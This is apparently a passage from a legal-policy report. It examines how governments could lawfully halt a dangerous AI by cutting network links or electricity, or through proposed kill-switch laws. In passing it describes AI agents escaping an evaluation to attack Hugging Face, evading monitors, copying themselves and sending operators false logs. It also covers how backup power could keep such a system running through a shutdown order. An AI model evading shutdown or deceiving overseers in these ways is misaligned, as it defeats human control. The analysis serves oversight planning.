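The operator of a colocation centre can disconnect a single tenant more precisely than the carriers can. Short cables inside the building connect each tenant's equipment to the carriers, and a technician can unplug one tenant's cables without affecting the others. If the operator refuses, the carriers may have to cut off the whole building. They could try to block only the tenant's IP addresses, but that fails if the tenant can send traffic through a neighbour's connection.

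The DNSChanger case suggests how long it can take to cut off machines without an emergency power. Criminals had infected computers around the world with software that sent users to the wrong websites. The Justice Department got a court's permission to take over the servers behind the scheme, and internet providers voluntarily helped cut off infected machines. The operation took many months and ran into 2012. West uses the case to argue that a power to quarantine parts of a network would be valuable, and that court orders and voluntary help may be too slow in an emergency.

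A disconnected AI can continue computing, training and using any data or machines inside the building as long as it has power, but it can no longer receive requests from outside or send commands there. Unlike a power cut, disconnection preserves the machines' memory and logs for investigators. Engineers will have to visit the site to examine them, because disconnection also cuts off their remote access.

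Some governments order network shutdowns or blocking far more freely than others. China has shut down the internet across whole regions, and the European Union has ordered providers to block Russian broadcasters.

### Cases A and B

In Case A, where a US developer refuses to stop serving its model from its own data centre, disconnecting the data centre would be physically effective. Only a few carriers would have to act, and they have no reason to defend the developer. The developer could no longer serve outside customers, which would prevent much of the harm a public model might do. But its staff could still use the model on site or carry the weights out on a disk.

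The developer's refusal is not a state or threat of war, so the president could not properly use the wire power. He could proclaim a national emergency and close the site's radio links, but the fibre would still work. If there were a real threat of war, say because a foreign military was about to seize control of the model, he could order the carriers to disconnect the site or put a department in charge of its network equipment. The developer would then be unlikely to persuade a judge that internet cables are not wire facilities, but would have a better chance of arguing that the power does not cover the servers.

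Case B, in which an agent runs on rented American capacity with no known foreign party, has the same legal gap. An agent that breaks into hospitals could certainly justify a national emergency, but that would again give the president only the radio power. Officials would do better to ask the host to act. A cloud provider can usually isolate a customer's machines from the network within minutes and preserve them as evidence, and hosting contracts often allow this when a customer is using the service to commit crimes. If the host refused, or if the agent had spread to several hosts, the government would need a court order or some other statute. If there were evidence that a foreign military was behind the agent, the president might be able to proclaim a threat of war and order every carrier involved to disconnect it.

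## Emergency control of electricity

Cutting a data centre's grid electricity stops an AI running there unless the data centre has its own power, whereas an AI that loses only its network connection can keep computing. The federal government's main emergency powers over electricity are sections 202(c) and 215A of the Federal Power Act, and Congress wrote both to keep the power on. Colgan and colleagues conclude that, under current law, neither federal nor state officials could quickly stop an AI by cutting its electricity. They are mostly right about federal officials, although a federal order could be lawful if the AI threatened the grid itself. Some states and cities have broader powers, and a utility might obey an order of doubtful legality.

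### Who can disconnect a data centre

An electric utility can usually cut power to a large customer within minutes by opening the circuit breakers at the customer's substation from its control room, and it can send an engineer if the remote controls fail. But utilities generally have a legal duty to serve their customers, and their terms of service list the grounds for disconnection, typically unpaid bills, meter tampering and dangerous wiring. The terms often also let the utility disconnect a customer on the order of a public authority, so the main legal question is which authority can lawfully give that order.

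A regional grid operator balances supply and demand across many utilities. PJM, for example, covers 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. When the grid is close to failing, the operator can tell utilities to shed load, which means cutting off some customers so that the rest keep power. It normally specifies how much power to cut, and each utility chooses which customers to disconnect. It has no authority to single out a data centre for the software it runs.

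State utility commissions regulate utilities' service to customers and could in principle order a disconnection, but they usually hold hearings first. Governors and mayors can move faster in an emergency. In August 2020 the mayor of Los Angeles had the city-owned utility cut off power to a house whose tenants kept holding large parties during the pandemic. Chinese authorities cut power on a far larger scale in 2021, to cryptocurrency mines. Virginia, the largest data-centre market in the United States, lets its governor restrict or allocate services and resources under an emergency programme. This power could plausibly cover electricity, though no governor is known to have used it against a single customer.

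The federal government has the least direct control. The Federal Power Act gives it authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, but leaves power plants and local distribution to the states except where it specifically provides otherwise. Some of the largest data centres connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines, which strengthens the federal claim to regulate the connection. Officials would still need one of the two emergency sections to cut it.

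### Can a power to connect be used to disconnect?

Section 202(c) lets the Energy Department order "temporary connections of facilities" and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy". The department may act during a war, or when it finds an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, by a shortage of electricity, facilities, fuel or water, or by "other causes". It may act without a request, notice or a hearing.

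Every measure on that list makes electricity flow. The best argument for using these measures to cut power off relies on the word "delivery". If the department can require a utility to deliver power, it can presumably say to whom, and in a shortage the power it directs to a hospital may have to come from a data centre. This argument is reasonable, but it works only when there is too little electricity for both, because otherwise disconnecting the data centre delivers nothing to anyone else. The government could also cite the department's power to choose whatever "will best meet the emergency", but those words cover only a choice among the listed measures, which do not include disconnection.

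Congress has used different language when it wanted to limit consumption. During the First World War, the federal Fuel Administration banned the heating of certain buildings on Mondays to save coal. Its authority came from the Food and Fuel Control Act of 1917, as the Michigan Law Review essay *The President and the Power Grid* explains. That law let the president control fuel to prevent scarcity and hoarding. Section 202(c), which Congress enacted eighteen years later, contains no language that broad.

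The condition for using the power is a second obstacle. The law firm Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026) points out that the department's regulations define an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy", although the words "or other causes" look open-ended. An AI that hacks hospitals does not cause a shortage of electricity. In a war the department does not need to find a shortage, but it can still order only the measures on the list.

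### How the department has stretched section 202(c)

The department rarely used the section until 2025. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* counts 21 orders between 1977 and 2024, each for a short crisis such as a hurricane or a cold spell, and 61 in the last two years. In April 2025 President Trump told the department to speed up its process for issuing these orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*.

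The best-known orders concern the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it at the end of May 2025, with the approval of state regulators and the regional grid operator. On May 23 the department ordered the company to keep the plant available for another 90 days. According to *The President and the Power Grid*, the department had never before issued a section 202(c) order on its own initiative. It kept renewing the order and issued similar ones for plants elsewhere. By April 2026 it had delayed the retirement of at least 4.4 gigawatts of coal capacity, according to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026).

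Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order, and on September 11, 2026, a unanimous panel of the federal appeals court in Washington set it aside. *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) limits the section to cases where "inadequate electricity supply" risks substantial harm and the department itself must act immediately. If the state can deal with the problem in time, the department must leave it to the state. The judges described the power as a last resort. They also warned that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" that the statute does not support, according to Howland's *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (2026).

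This makes it very hard to defend a section 202(c) order against an AI that does not threaten the electricity supply. The court did give the department some flexibility on timing. A failing nuclear plant that might cause a serious outage in three years could count as an emergency now, if immediate action were the only way to prevent the outage and the state would not act. By the same reasoning, the department could respond to an AI's attack on power stations before it caused any blackout, but the danger would still have to be a shortage of electricity.

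Events at the plant are less reassuring for anyone relying on the courts. The ruling came almost 16 months after an order that lasted 90 days. Consumers Energy obeyed throughout, and after the ruling it said it was still complying with the order then in force, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Appellate Court Kills Trump Bid to Keep 'Old, Expensive, and Dirty'*. On November 13 the department issued a seventh order for the plant. Walton (2026) reported in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that the company had by then spent more than $300 million keeping it open. A utility that bears such costs under orders of doubtful legality might well obey a similarly doubtful order to cut off power.

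However, a utility would have less legal protection for cutting off a data centre's power. Section 202(c) shields a firm that has to break an environmental law to comply with an order, even if a court later sets the order aside. That helps the owner of a coal plant, but it would not obviously protect a utility that a data centre sued for breach of contract.

### The orders on backup generators

In 2026 the department began using section 202(c) on data centres themselves. Before a January snowstorm, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that they should call on backup generators at data centres, factories and shops if their region came close to a blackout, according to Mint's *Trump administration taps data centres for backup power ahead of snowstorm*. On June 30, during a heatwave, the department issued a similar order for the PJM region. BGR's *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency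 Energy Backups* notes that it exempted first responders, air traffic control, water treatment and natural gas facilities. The order was meant to leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning, according to Hale (2026) in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*. Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that another emergency order, in October, authorised a distributor to direct "large-load customers" to backup power if necessary.

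These orders come closer to disconnecting data centres than anything else the department has done under the section. They also suggest a way round the missing word, because the department can require generation, and a data centre that generates all its own electricity draws none from the grid.

But these orders are meant to save grid power without interrupting the data centre's work, so an AI would keep running as before on diesel generators. They would be more useful as preparation, since grid operators now have some practice in reaching large data centres quickly and working out which customers to spare.

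### Section 215A and attacks on the grid

Congress added section 215A to the Act in 2015 to deal with attacks on the power system. It applies once the president identifies a grid security emergency, which the U.S. Code's *Critical electric infrastructure security* defines as the "occurrence or imminent danger of" certain events. These are malicious acts using electronic communication, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms that disrupt the devices or networks on which the grid's reliability depends, and direct physical attacks on important grid equipment. In each case there must be "significant adverse effects" on the grid's reliability, or an imminent danger of them.

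The president must give the energy secretary a written directive or determination that identifies the emergency. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the emergency is "declared" once the secretary receives this document. The secretary can then issue orders to any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure, and to the bodies that enforce reliability standards. According to Utility Dive, an order expires after at most 15 days, but the secretary can reissue it with the president's authorisation. No president is known to have declared such an emergency.

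The wording suits a cut-off order much better than section 202(c) does. The secretary may order whatever "emergency measures" he judges necessary to protect or restore the grid's reliability, according to the Department of Energy's *Grid Security Emergency Orders*. If an AI in a known building were attacking the computers that control power stations, disconnecting that building would easily qualify. The order could go to the utility, which is certainly an operator of grid equipment. The secretary might also address the data centre directly as a "user", although it is unsettled whether that term covers a customer that only buys electricity.

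Emergency powers over electricity are limited by their purpose, which is to keep the grid reliable. An AI that steals money, copies itself to rented servers or helps someone design a weapon may be far more dangerous than a brief blackout without making the grid less reliable. To show an imminent danger to the grid, the government would need evidence such as stolen passwords for grid control systems, or attempts to reach those systems. It could argue that an AI able to break into hospitals could also break into utilities, but that ability alone is not an imminent danger.

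A developer might also object that an AI cannot commit a "malicious" act if no human meant harm. Courts would probably be unsympathetic if the attack were real. The word "malicious" describes the act, and it would be odd if the government's power to defend the grid depended on whether software can have bad intentions.

In Case B, the agent's victims include utilities, but access to a utility's billing system would not be enough to justify an emergency order. If investigators found that the agent had reached the systems that open breakers or control generators, the president could sign a directive that day, and the secretary could order the colocation centre's power cut. This is the clearest situation in which federal officials could lawfully cut off an AI's electricity. Neither section helps in Case C, where the utility is foreign.

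### Rules for cutting off large customers

State curtailment laws, which can force customers to cut their power use, come closer to authorising disconnection. Texas enacted the best-known one, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. It mostly concerns customers that use at least 75 megawatts, enough for a large data centre. Before connecting such a customer after 2025, a utility must install any equipment needed to cut the customer's power during rolling blackouts. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, can also require large customers to reduce their demand or switch to backup generators during an energy emergency.

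Other regions are pursuing similar measures. Particle News' *States and grid operators advance emergency cutoffs for AI data centers* describes a PJM proposal that would have left some new data centres without guaranteed power in emergencies. Technology companies and several governors objected, preferring incentives and arrangements for data centres to bring their own generation. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid on the Great Plains, planned to expand programmes that reduce demand from its biggest customers.

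Like the federal backup orders, these rules are meant to prevent a shortage from becoming a wider blackout. ERCOT could not honestly declare an energy emergency when supply is ample just to stop one customer's computing. A false declaration would be easy to expose because ERCOT publishes data on supply and demand.

The equipment is still useful because a breaker that the utility can open remotely for a blackout can also carry out any other lawful disconnection order. Testing it for blackouts also prepares it for those orders. The Texas legislature could extend the law to require disconnection when the governor or a court finds that an AI system threatens life. It would probably also have to remove the option of switching to backup power, which could keep the AI running.

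The federal proceedings of 2026 concern how data centres connect to the grid. Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power, to write rules giving it oversight of large customers' connections, which states typically handle. His proposal covered new customers above 20 megawatts connecting to the transmission system, and would give faster connections to those willing to accept curtailment. Their connection agreements could in principle also require them to accept disconnection under a lawful emergency order. But FERC's job is to keep wholesale power reliable and its terms fair, so a condition based on the dangers of an AI model would be open to challenge. A state legislature would have a firmer basis for imposing such a condition, since states have general authority over public safety.

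### Data centres that run without the grid

Cutting off grid power rarely shuts down a conventional data centre. Batteries take over immediately and typically last about 5 to 15 minutes at full load, and diesel generators usually start in less than a minute. The Uptime Institute, whose ratings many operators follow, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and operators commonly keep enough for one to three days.

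Operators can supplement stored fuel with deliveries, but diesel is bulky. A large generator burns roughly 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site needs about 7,000 gallons an hour, which is most of a road tanker. A gigawatt site would need seven or eight tankers an hour, so its stored fuel might limit how long it could run at full power.

Some AI data centres have less backup power, because a training run can restart from a saved copy after an outage. In November 2025 Microsoft said its new AI site near Atlanta had no on-site generators or battery backup for its AI chips and relied on a very dependable grid connection. Cutting grid power to a site without this backup stops its AI chips at once.

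Other operators are building their own power plants. The risk-analysis firm Occam Edge tracks 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that would use on-site power as their main supply, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). In *As data centers go off-grid, utilities face new cost and planning risks*, Owens and Bazilian (2026) expect that by 2030 data centres will supply some or all of the power for a meaningful share of new capacity themselves. A utility cannot cut power to a site with no grid connection. Officials would have to stop the site's gas supply, which falls under different laws, or send someone to turn off the plant.

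Announced plants can still be delayed before they are finished, though. In July 2026 New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for a planned 2.5-gigawatt Oracle campus, which could delay the campus by years. Refusing a permit is a strong power before construction, but it is almost useless against a site that is already running.

Three events in Virginia show how well backup power works. In July 2024 a fault on a high-voltage line near Washington caused repeated dips in voltage. Protective equipment switched about 60 data centres to backup power, which removed about 1.5 gigawatts of demand from the grid almost at once. In the summer of 2025 a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, the centre of the region's data centre industry, and the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. The third event, in July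 2026, involved a much smaller data centre with no grid supply. Its gas turbines failed for 24 hours, and diesel generators carried the load.

In Virginia in 2025, repair crews were working to restore the supply and nobody interfered with fuel deliveries. A government enforcing a cut-off order could block those deliveries, so the several days in Loudoun County are not a reliable guide to how long a site could keep running under such an order.

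### What a power cut does to everyone else

Cutting power to a shared building affects every tenant, and cloud data centres often serve hospitals, banks and public agencies that do not know which building they depend on. A colocation operator can switch off one tenant's racks, but the utility supplies the whole building through a single connection and cannot cut off one tenant alone.

Suddenly disconnecting a site can also disturb the grid. Supply and demand have to match from second to second, and in the 2024 event the loss of so much demand raised the voltage, so operators had to switch equipment out of service to lower it. According to Fortune's *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), demand at AI sites already swings within seconds by as much as factories, towns or even cities consume. A utility that planned to disconnect a gigawatt site would want to warn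 the grid operator and, if the site cooperated, reduce the load in stages. A hostile site operator or a compromised control system might make a staged reduction impossible. If someone deliberately caused such swings to damage the grid, the site might fall within section 215A.

### Is there really no lawful fast shutdown?

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut power could fail, including the difficulty of finding where the agent is running, on-site backup power, and multiple legal and institutional uncertainties. They also observe that an AI might compromise the computer systems that would carry out the order. They think current proposals do little about this because they concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it.

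Location is the most basic of these problems, because a utility can disconnect only an address and an agent may be running at several. But every cut-off order has this weakness, and the hardware is identifiable in the paper's main scenario. The problem of compromised systems is partly solved because an engineer can usually operate a substation breaker by hand. Backup power is the most serious physical obstacle, and most sites have it.

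The legal claim is too broad. Section 215A allows a fast, lawful order when the AI endangers the grid. Los Angeles used a mayor's emergency authority to disconnect a private house, and Virginia's emergency law is worded broadly enough to support a governor's order. A utility whose terms of service allow disconnection at a public authority's request may readily comply. State and local powers may therefore be available against a data centre, but they vary from place to place and are untested, and a governor who used one would certainly face a lawsuit.

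The claim is stronger for federal officials facing an AI that does not interfere with the grid. They could try to use the Defense Production Act to allocate the electricity to other users, but, as with computing power, they would need a real use for what they took. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, which takes time. They accept that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. The legal gap therefore matters most in lesser emergencies, when officials still expect to justify themselves to a judge and utilities still consult their lawyers.

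### Case A, hour by hour

Suppose the developer that refuses to stop runs a 100-megawatt data centre in Virginia with ten minutes of battery backup and 48 hours of diesel. The developer's model has begun helping users break into banks, and the White House decides at noon on Monday to cut the power.

The Energy Department's lawyers could rule out section 202(c) within an hour, because the region has enough electricity. Section 215A would take longer to assess. If the model had also attacked grid control systems, the president could sign a directive and the utility could have an order by mid-afternoon. It hasn't, so the directive would have to claim a danger to the grid without evidence. It would make more sense for officials to call the governor and the utility.

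The governor might declare a state emergency and sign an order by 6 p.m., which would be quick for a power nobody has used this way. The utility would check the order, warn the grid operator, and open the breakers at perhaps 7 p.m. The data center's batteries would take over at once and its generators soon afterwards, so the model's users might notice nothing.

On Monday evening the developer's lawyers would ask a judge to suspend the order, while the site continued to burn 7,000 gallons of diesel an hour. Officials could ask fuel suppliers to refuse deliveries, and most would probably agree once they understood the situation. If a supplier did not, the government could use the Defense Production Act to place priority orders for that supplier's diesel, provided the government had a defence use for it. Without deliveries, the site's tanks would run dry at about 7 p.m. on Wednesday.

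A determined developer could stretch its generator fuel to about 20 days by turning off nine-tenths of its machines and serving only its most valuable customers. That would be long enough for a judge to hear the case and decide whether officials could enter the site and turn off the generators themselves.

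## Shutdown powers written for AI

Laws on sanctions, exports, production, communications and electricity can be used to stop an AI only when they happen to fit its circumstances. Lawmakers have begun to write laws for AI itself. Two bills before the US Congress in late 2026 would let an official order a developer to shut down a model, which very few of the rules already in force allow.

### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

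Perez looked for stopping powers in forty AI-governance instruments, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and company safety policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it: the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act.

Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The others mostly suspend a service or end someone's right to use it. For example, if a licensee alters a generative AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, California's law requires the provider to revoke the licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

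The figure of seven out of forty makes coverage look worse than it is, because thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately, and about a dozen are voluntary standards or pledges that could not have bound anyone. He also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, some of which let officials take a system out of service. His more important finding, that no instrument in force covers servers, chips or power, does not depend on the count. None of the instruments provides for a halt at several sites at once, either.

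Several American states require only reporting. California requires developers to report when a model deceives them to escape their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and New York will require the same from January 2027. If a reportable incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the officials who receive the report power to stop the model.

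### Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization comes close to authorising a cut-off order. According to Perez, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Officials need not show a foreign threat, a power shortage or a breach of the law, which makes this trigger much better suited to a dangerous AI than most American ones.

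A company may receive a valid shutdown request and have nothing to activate, because the science minister can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown function. The act also doesn't specify which agency should take action, and no dedicated body exists to coordinate the agencies. A second Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the government fund research into how to build the shutdown function. It also lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

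Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can themselves require a suspension or recall "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail to act. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, the authorities can also request suspension if they decide there is a risk of serious harm, even without an incident.

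A cloud company that offers an AI model under its own name might count as a provider under either country's law. A colocation operator probably would not, and a utility almost certainly would not.

### What the White House has authorised

Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed about a week before the June 2026 export-control order to Anthropic, creates no power to halt a model. As Perez describes it, the order directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. That section expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution can only punish an attack, not interrupt it. The order divides security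 tasks among five senior officials without putting any of them in charge.

The disclaimer applies only to the section on the voluntary scheme, so it does not remove any of the government's powers under other statutes. The Commerce Department used one of those powers a week later.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 29, 2026, authorises even less. Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and recommends that each company have internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator and a board committee. Perez found nothing in it about halting an AI system. Nvidia and Google are also large infrastructure providers, but neither promised in the accord to cut off a dangerous customer.

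### Why a legal power may not be enough

A shutdown order has no effect unless someone can carry it out, and Perez's study of the AI Incident Database shows how often legal authority or technical means were missing. Perez used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex as coders to record what had stopped each system, if anything, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. He resolved their disagreements under rules he had set in advance, and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He excluded 187 of the 1,400 incidents because the AI was incidental to the harm.

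Somebody stopped the system in 241 of the remaining 1,213 incidents.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Nobody stopped it in the other 972 cases. In 340 of those, a stop was available but went unused. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technology was missing. Legal authority was missing in 506 of them. For agentic systems the pattern reversed, and the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

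Those 30 cases provide little evidence about software in a data centre, because only six involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots, and building a car that recognises a lorry in time is a different problem from closing a cloud account. The classification is also unreliable. The two models' feasibility labels matched in only about 60 per cent of incidents, and Perez considers their autonomy labels the least reliable. The legal share is large partly because he coded deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. People are also less likely to report a harm that somebody quietly prevented, so the database probably understates how often stops succeed.

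The figures still support making companies build and maintain a way to stop their systems before an emergency. The main American bill starts there.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that no existing law guarantees that the biggest AI companies can shut their systems down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

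The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. A company must comply if it operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the system to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Homeland Security Department, through its cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions every year.

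Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to make covered companies maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop the model's inference;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

When it writes these rules, the department must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing the system or moving customers to an earlier version.

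The emergency power requires that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. The bill defines four kinds: interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, the system hiding from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms, and loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Perez criticises the bill for reacting to completed incidents instead of imminent harm. That criticism fits the category for deaths and damage, but a system can hide from its monitors or pursue an unintended goal before it has hurt anyone. The bill defines loss of control so broadly that officials could probably treat many ordinary malfunctions as covered incidents.

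The exception for testing may be a bigger problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered the July attack, which began inside an OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased model. The government could argue that the exception didn't apply, because the bill's definition of red-teaming, a kind of adversarial testing, requires a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. It would still have to show that the bill covered a model OpenAI had not yet offered to anyone.

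After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order the company to take action proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

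Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The department could impose these penalties only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, though it could ask the attorney general to seek a court order sooner. The bill has no criminal penalties. It sets no end date for a shutdown order and no conditions for restarting the system.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on January 3, 2027. If Congress did not, he would have to reintroduce it.

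### Why the bill would miss cloud firms and utilities

An order under the bill can go only to a covered company, and all three conditions must apply. A utility is not covered because it does not operate an AI system or offer one to customers. Colocation operators and cloud companies that only rent out machines are excluded for the same reason. A cloud company that sells access to a leading model as its own hosted service might be covered for that service. The department could then order it to stop serving the model, but not to disconnect a tenant running a private copy on rented servers.

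The department might be able to get around this by using its power to update the definitions each year. It could try to include large cloud companies on the grounds that they advance AI capabilities relevant to national security, one of the factors it must consider. Adding electric utilities would be much harder to defend.

In Case B, the agent's owner might earn far less than $500 million. If the owner held its own copy of the model, there would probably be nobody to order under the bill. In Case A, where a US developer refuses to stop, the company is easy to identify, but there may be no qualifying incident. Under the bill, a model that does exactly what its developer intends, without hiding anything, is not out of control. The developer's refusal could count as interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, but only if somebody already had the legal authority to give one.

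### The FRONTIER Act and SB 1047

A second bipartisan bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, fits Case A better. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", regardless of the developer's intentions. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model evading control. Because an order can cover internal use, a developer could not comply by closing its public service while still using the model itself.

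The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, without warning the developer if the danger left no time to do so. It would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within the first ten days, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison, on top of civil penalties of up to $10 million a day.

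The bill does not provide for orders addressed to cloud providers or utilities, but an order against the developer would also bind anyone who knows of it and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer. A cloud company that kept hosting a suspended model after receiving a copy of the order would be taking a serious risk, while a utility that only supplied electricity would have a better defence.

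Another clause could make infrastructure orders harder to issue. As introduced, it would make the bill the only way federal officials, including the president, could limit a frontier developer's use of a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers any action with that effect, so it would probably block an order under the Defense Production Act or the Federal Power Act to cut off the developer's computing or electricity because of such a risk. Congress would replace several doubtful powers with one clear power over the developer, but if the developer defied it, officials might have fewer ways to act through its suppliers. The clause would not protect a thief running a stolen copy, because the thief is not a frontier developer, but the bill's halt power would not directly reach the thief either.

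The bill is also disputed because it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as incident reporting. In November, its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep stricter state rules, but no new bill text had appeared by November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast.

California came closer to binding infrastructure firms directly. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down the training run, the model and every derivative they controlled. Operators of computing clusters, which are large groups of connected machines, would also have needed a shutdown capability for any customer using enough computing to train such a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The bill would have given cloud companies a tested way to switch off a large customer's machines, but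 no official could have ordered them to use it immediately. The cluster requirement would not have covered an AI agent running on a few rented servers, because the agent would have used too little computing.

### Perez's proposal for orders to infrastructure firms

Perez would combine a duty to build the switch with a public power to order its use. The agency that supervises an AI system could order compute providers, model hosts and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to interrupt specified activity when necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. The agency would have to give reasons for each order, set the conditions for restarting, and name who could certify that the system met them. Each order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was needed, and affected parties could have it reviewed promptly. His examples leave out utilities and chipmakers,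 so Congress would have to name them if it wanted the power to cover them.

The firms would also have to agree on an interruption plan before deployment. Perez uses the Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008, as an example of what happens without compulsion. Antivirus companies, internet-address registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant later said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

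A government could use such orders to punish a company it dislikes. In August 2026, a federal court found that one of the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic was retaliation for the company's public statements. Orders to infrastructure firms might make this abuse easier, because a cloud provider has less reason to contest an order than the customer it would cut off. Perez's time limits and requirement to give reasons would help, but a small company could lose most of its business in a week offline. Congress could require officials to notify the AI's owner at the same time as the supplier. It could also adopt the FRONTIER Act's rule against repeating a provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. The danger exists under current law too, since the June 2026 letter to Anthropic included no explanation of why the restriction was necessary and no end date.

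Mistakes are harder to prevent. An agency acting within hours may misidentify the system responsible, or fail to realise that a hospital depends on it. Perez would require orders to specify the activity to be stopped and to limit disruption to other users. But officials can be that precise only when they know what the agent is doing, and in Case B it is sending its operator false logs. He also wants hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service during an interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. That would make a mistaken order less harmful, although somebody would have to pay for the backup arrangements.

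The risk of forged orders grows as more firms receive the power to stop a system, because an attacker has more people to deceive. Perez would require each firm to authenticate the command and check that the sender has authority to give it, using channels the AI agent cannot reach. The American procedure for shutting down mobile networks already includes a verification step. Verification might take minutes if contacts and codes are agreed in advance, but otherwise it could take hours, which would be too long. An agent that can steal credentials might also forge permission to restart, so a provider should check an order to reconnect a system as carefully as an order to cut it off.

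## Courts, constitutional limits and the time an order takes

Until Congress passes a shutdown law, officials who want to cut off an AI must either use one of the older statutes and defend the order in court afterwards, or ask a judge for an order first. Colgan and colleagues regard the courts as the realistic route when firms will not act voluntarily. A court order has a firmer legal basis than an executive order, which can take effect within hours but which a court can strike down a year later. However, a court order has no effect until a judge signs it.

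### From alarm to cut-off

Someone must first notice the problem and trace it. In July 2026 OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. Other cases have taken longer. Hackers stole about $600 million in cryptocurrency from the Ronin network on March 23, 2022. Its operators noticed six days later, and the FBI named North Korean hackers on April 14. An order to a host can require less evidence than identifying the attackers does, because officials may only need to know which machines to disconnect.

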